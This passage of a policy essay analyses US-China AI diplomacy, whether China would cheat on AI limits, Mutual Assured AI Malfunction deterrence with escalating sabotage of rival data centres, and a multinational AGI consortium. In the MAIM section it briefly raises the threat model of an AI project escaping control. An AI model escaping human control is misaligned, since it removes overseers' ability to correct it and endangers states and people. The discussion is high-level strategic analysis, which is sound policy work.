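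Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, in which American laboratories had to keep their lead. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

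None of these agreements limits how capable a model may be, and a side that keeps them loses little if the other cheats. If the United States reports an accident and China hides one, the United States suffers some embarrassment. The promise about military decisions could matter more, because a state that secretly let AI start an attack might react faster, but neither side has to give up any weapons or research. The two governments have begun with the kind of agreement Jervis would expect to be easiest, because a state loses little if its partner cheats.

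### Would China cheat while the United States complied?

Dodge and Hochberg wrote their July 2026 essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that any serious limit would favour China, for two reasons:

- American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies could ignore it.
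- China is behind in advanced models and in the chips to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and with Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also think inspections can't work, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. They propose instead that the United States go as fast as possible and deny China chips, tools and talent.

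The historical record supports their distrust more than their pessimism about inspections. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspections, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it, more than twice as many as the United States. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

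Their own policy also depends on controlling chips. They cite estimates that the West's hold over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they want strict controls on everything from hardware to cloud access. Governments that could track chips well enough to hold China back could also limit the size of a hidden Chinese data centre. Dodge and Hochberg describe serious leaks in the present controls, including an alleged fraud in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips. Such leaks would weaken both an agreement and a policy of denial.

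The second reason, that China is behind, partly weakens the first. Under a limit that holds back the leader, China has a lot to lose if the United States discovers a violation and starts racing again. That gives China a reason to comply, or at least to cheat only if it is confident it won't get caught.

In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman replies more generally that talks on AI rest on mutual interest, not trust. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, takes a similar view in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* and wants practical cooperation alongside competition. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites official Chinese documents on AI governance and the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed. These documents are weak evidence against Dodge and Hochberg, because a government that planned to cheat could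 publish or sign them as easily as one that didn't.

Chinese officials have their own fears. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China objected to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Chinese officials could see a limit on AI as a way to make the American lead permanent, while Dodge and Hochberg see it as a way for China to close the gap.

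China may also have more reason to fear that the United States will openly withdraw from an agreement than that it will secretly cheat. American law may make companies obey a treaty, but it doesn't stop a president from leaving one. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and the Geneva talks lapsed when a new president took office.

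The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua raises a different worry, that either side could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. This could happen even if both sides were keeping all their promises. The new incident channel might reduce this risk.

### From belief to sabotage

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead can try to stop the rival by force, instead of racing or signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, centers on a form of deterrence based on this option, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance, and because every state expects this, none makes the attempt.

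The sabotage could start with spying and hidden interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power supplies and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would have a reason to act whether it expected the project to succeed or to escape control, since either could threaten the rival's survival. To make the arrangement more stable, they want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let others see enough to avoid panic.

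Pruet and colleagues explain why it matters whether states expect gradual or sudden progress by imagining one state that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. If AI brings benefits gradually, the weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If it expects a sudden jump to a decisive advantage, attacking may look like the smaller loss. A weaker state that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack, even if it is wrong about how much time it has.

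A simple calculation shows how strong the belief has to be. Let d be the chance, in the weaker state's eyes, that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and let D be what it would lose. If sabotage works with probability s and costs the attacker A, including any retaliation, it is worthwhile when

s × d × D > A.

Suppose D is 100 and s is one half. A missile strike that costs 40 makes sense only if d is above 80 percent, while a deniable cyberattack that costs 2 makes sense if d is above 4 percent. A state could therefore doubt that a lead would be decisive and still find it worth sabotaging a rival's training run as insurance. If the victim treats the cyberattack as an act of war, however, it costs much more than the attacker assumed.

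Critics of MAIM doubt that the threat would be clear or effective enough to deter anyone. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that outsiders can't easily tell how close a project is to success, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also make a case against MAIM in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress in AI has no equally obvious line for a rival to cross. Fully automated AI research might serve as that line, but outsiders couldn't easily see when a rival had reached it.

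Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A state that expected attacks on its data centres might scatter them or put them underground, and its rival could take this as preparation for a secret bid for dominance. Scattered or underground sites would also be harder to inspect under a later agreement.

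States may still attempt sabotage despite these problems. A threat too unreliable to deter a rival can still lead to an attack if the state that made it becomes frightened enough. MAIM may also slow down a leader who thinks a decisive lead is impossible, if rivals appear ready to bomb the data centres to prevent one.

### Would a shared programme remove the fear?

Some proposals, such as Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's Multinational AGI Consortium, would remove the reason for an attack by having rivals build the most advanced AI together. If both countries' researchers work on the same system and both governments get the results, neither can gain a decisive lead from it. Each government can also see how far the work has progressed, which reduces the risk of an attack based on a false alarm.

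A state could still cheat by running its own secret project, so the parties would need much the same inspections as under a ban. But that state would have to overtake the shared project as well as its rival. If the shared project had 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a state hid 1 percent, the state would have to use each chip 80 times better to match the project's computing power. Under a ban, the hidden 1 percent might be the only chips doing forbidden work.

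The drawback is that everyone in the project learns how to build the most advanced systems. Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace, the American proposal of 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of that technology ended up in national weapons programmes, along with people trained under Atoms for Peace. A state that left a shared AI project would take its researchers' knowledge with it, and perhaps a copy of the model, so its breakout time could be very short. But the other members would have the same knowledge, which would make it harder for that state to get far ahead.

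Governments would also have to decide who gives up what first. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority and give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A shared AI programme would raise the same dispute, because the United States would have to decide whether to share its best models before China opened its data centres to inspectors.
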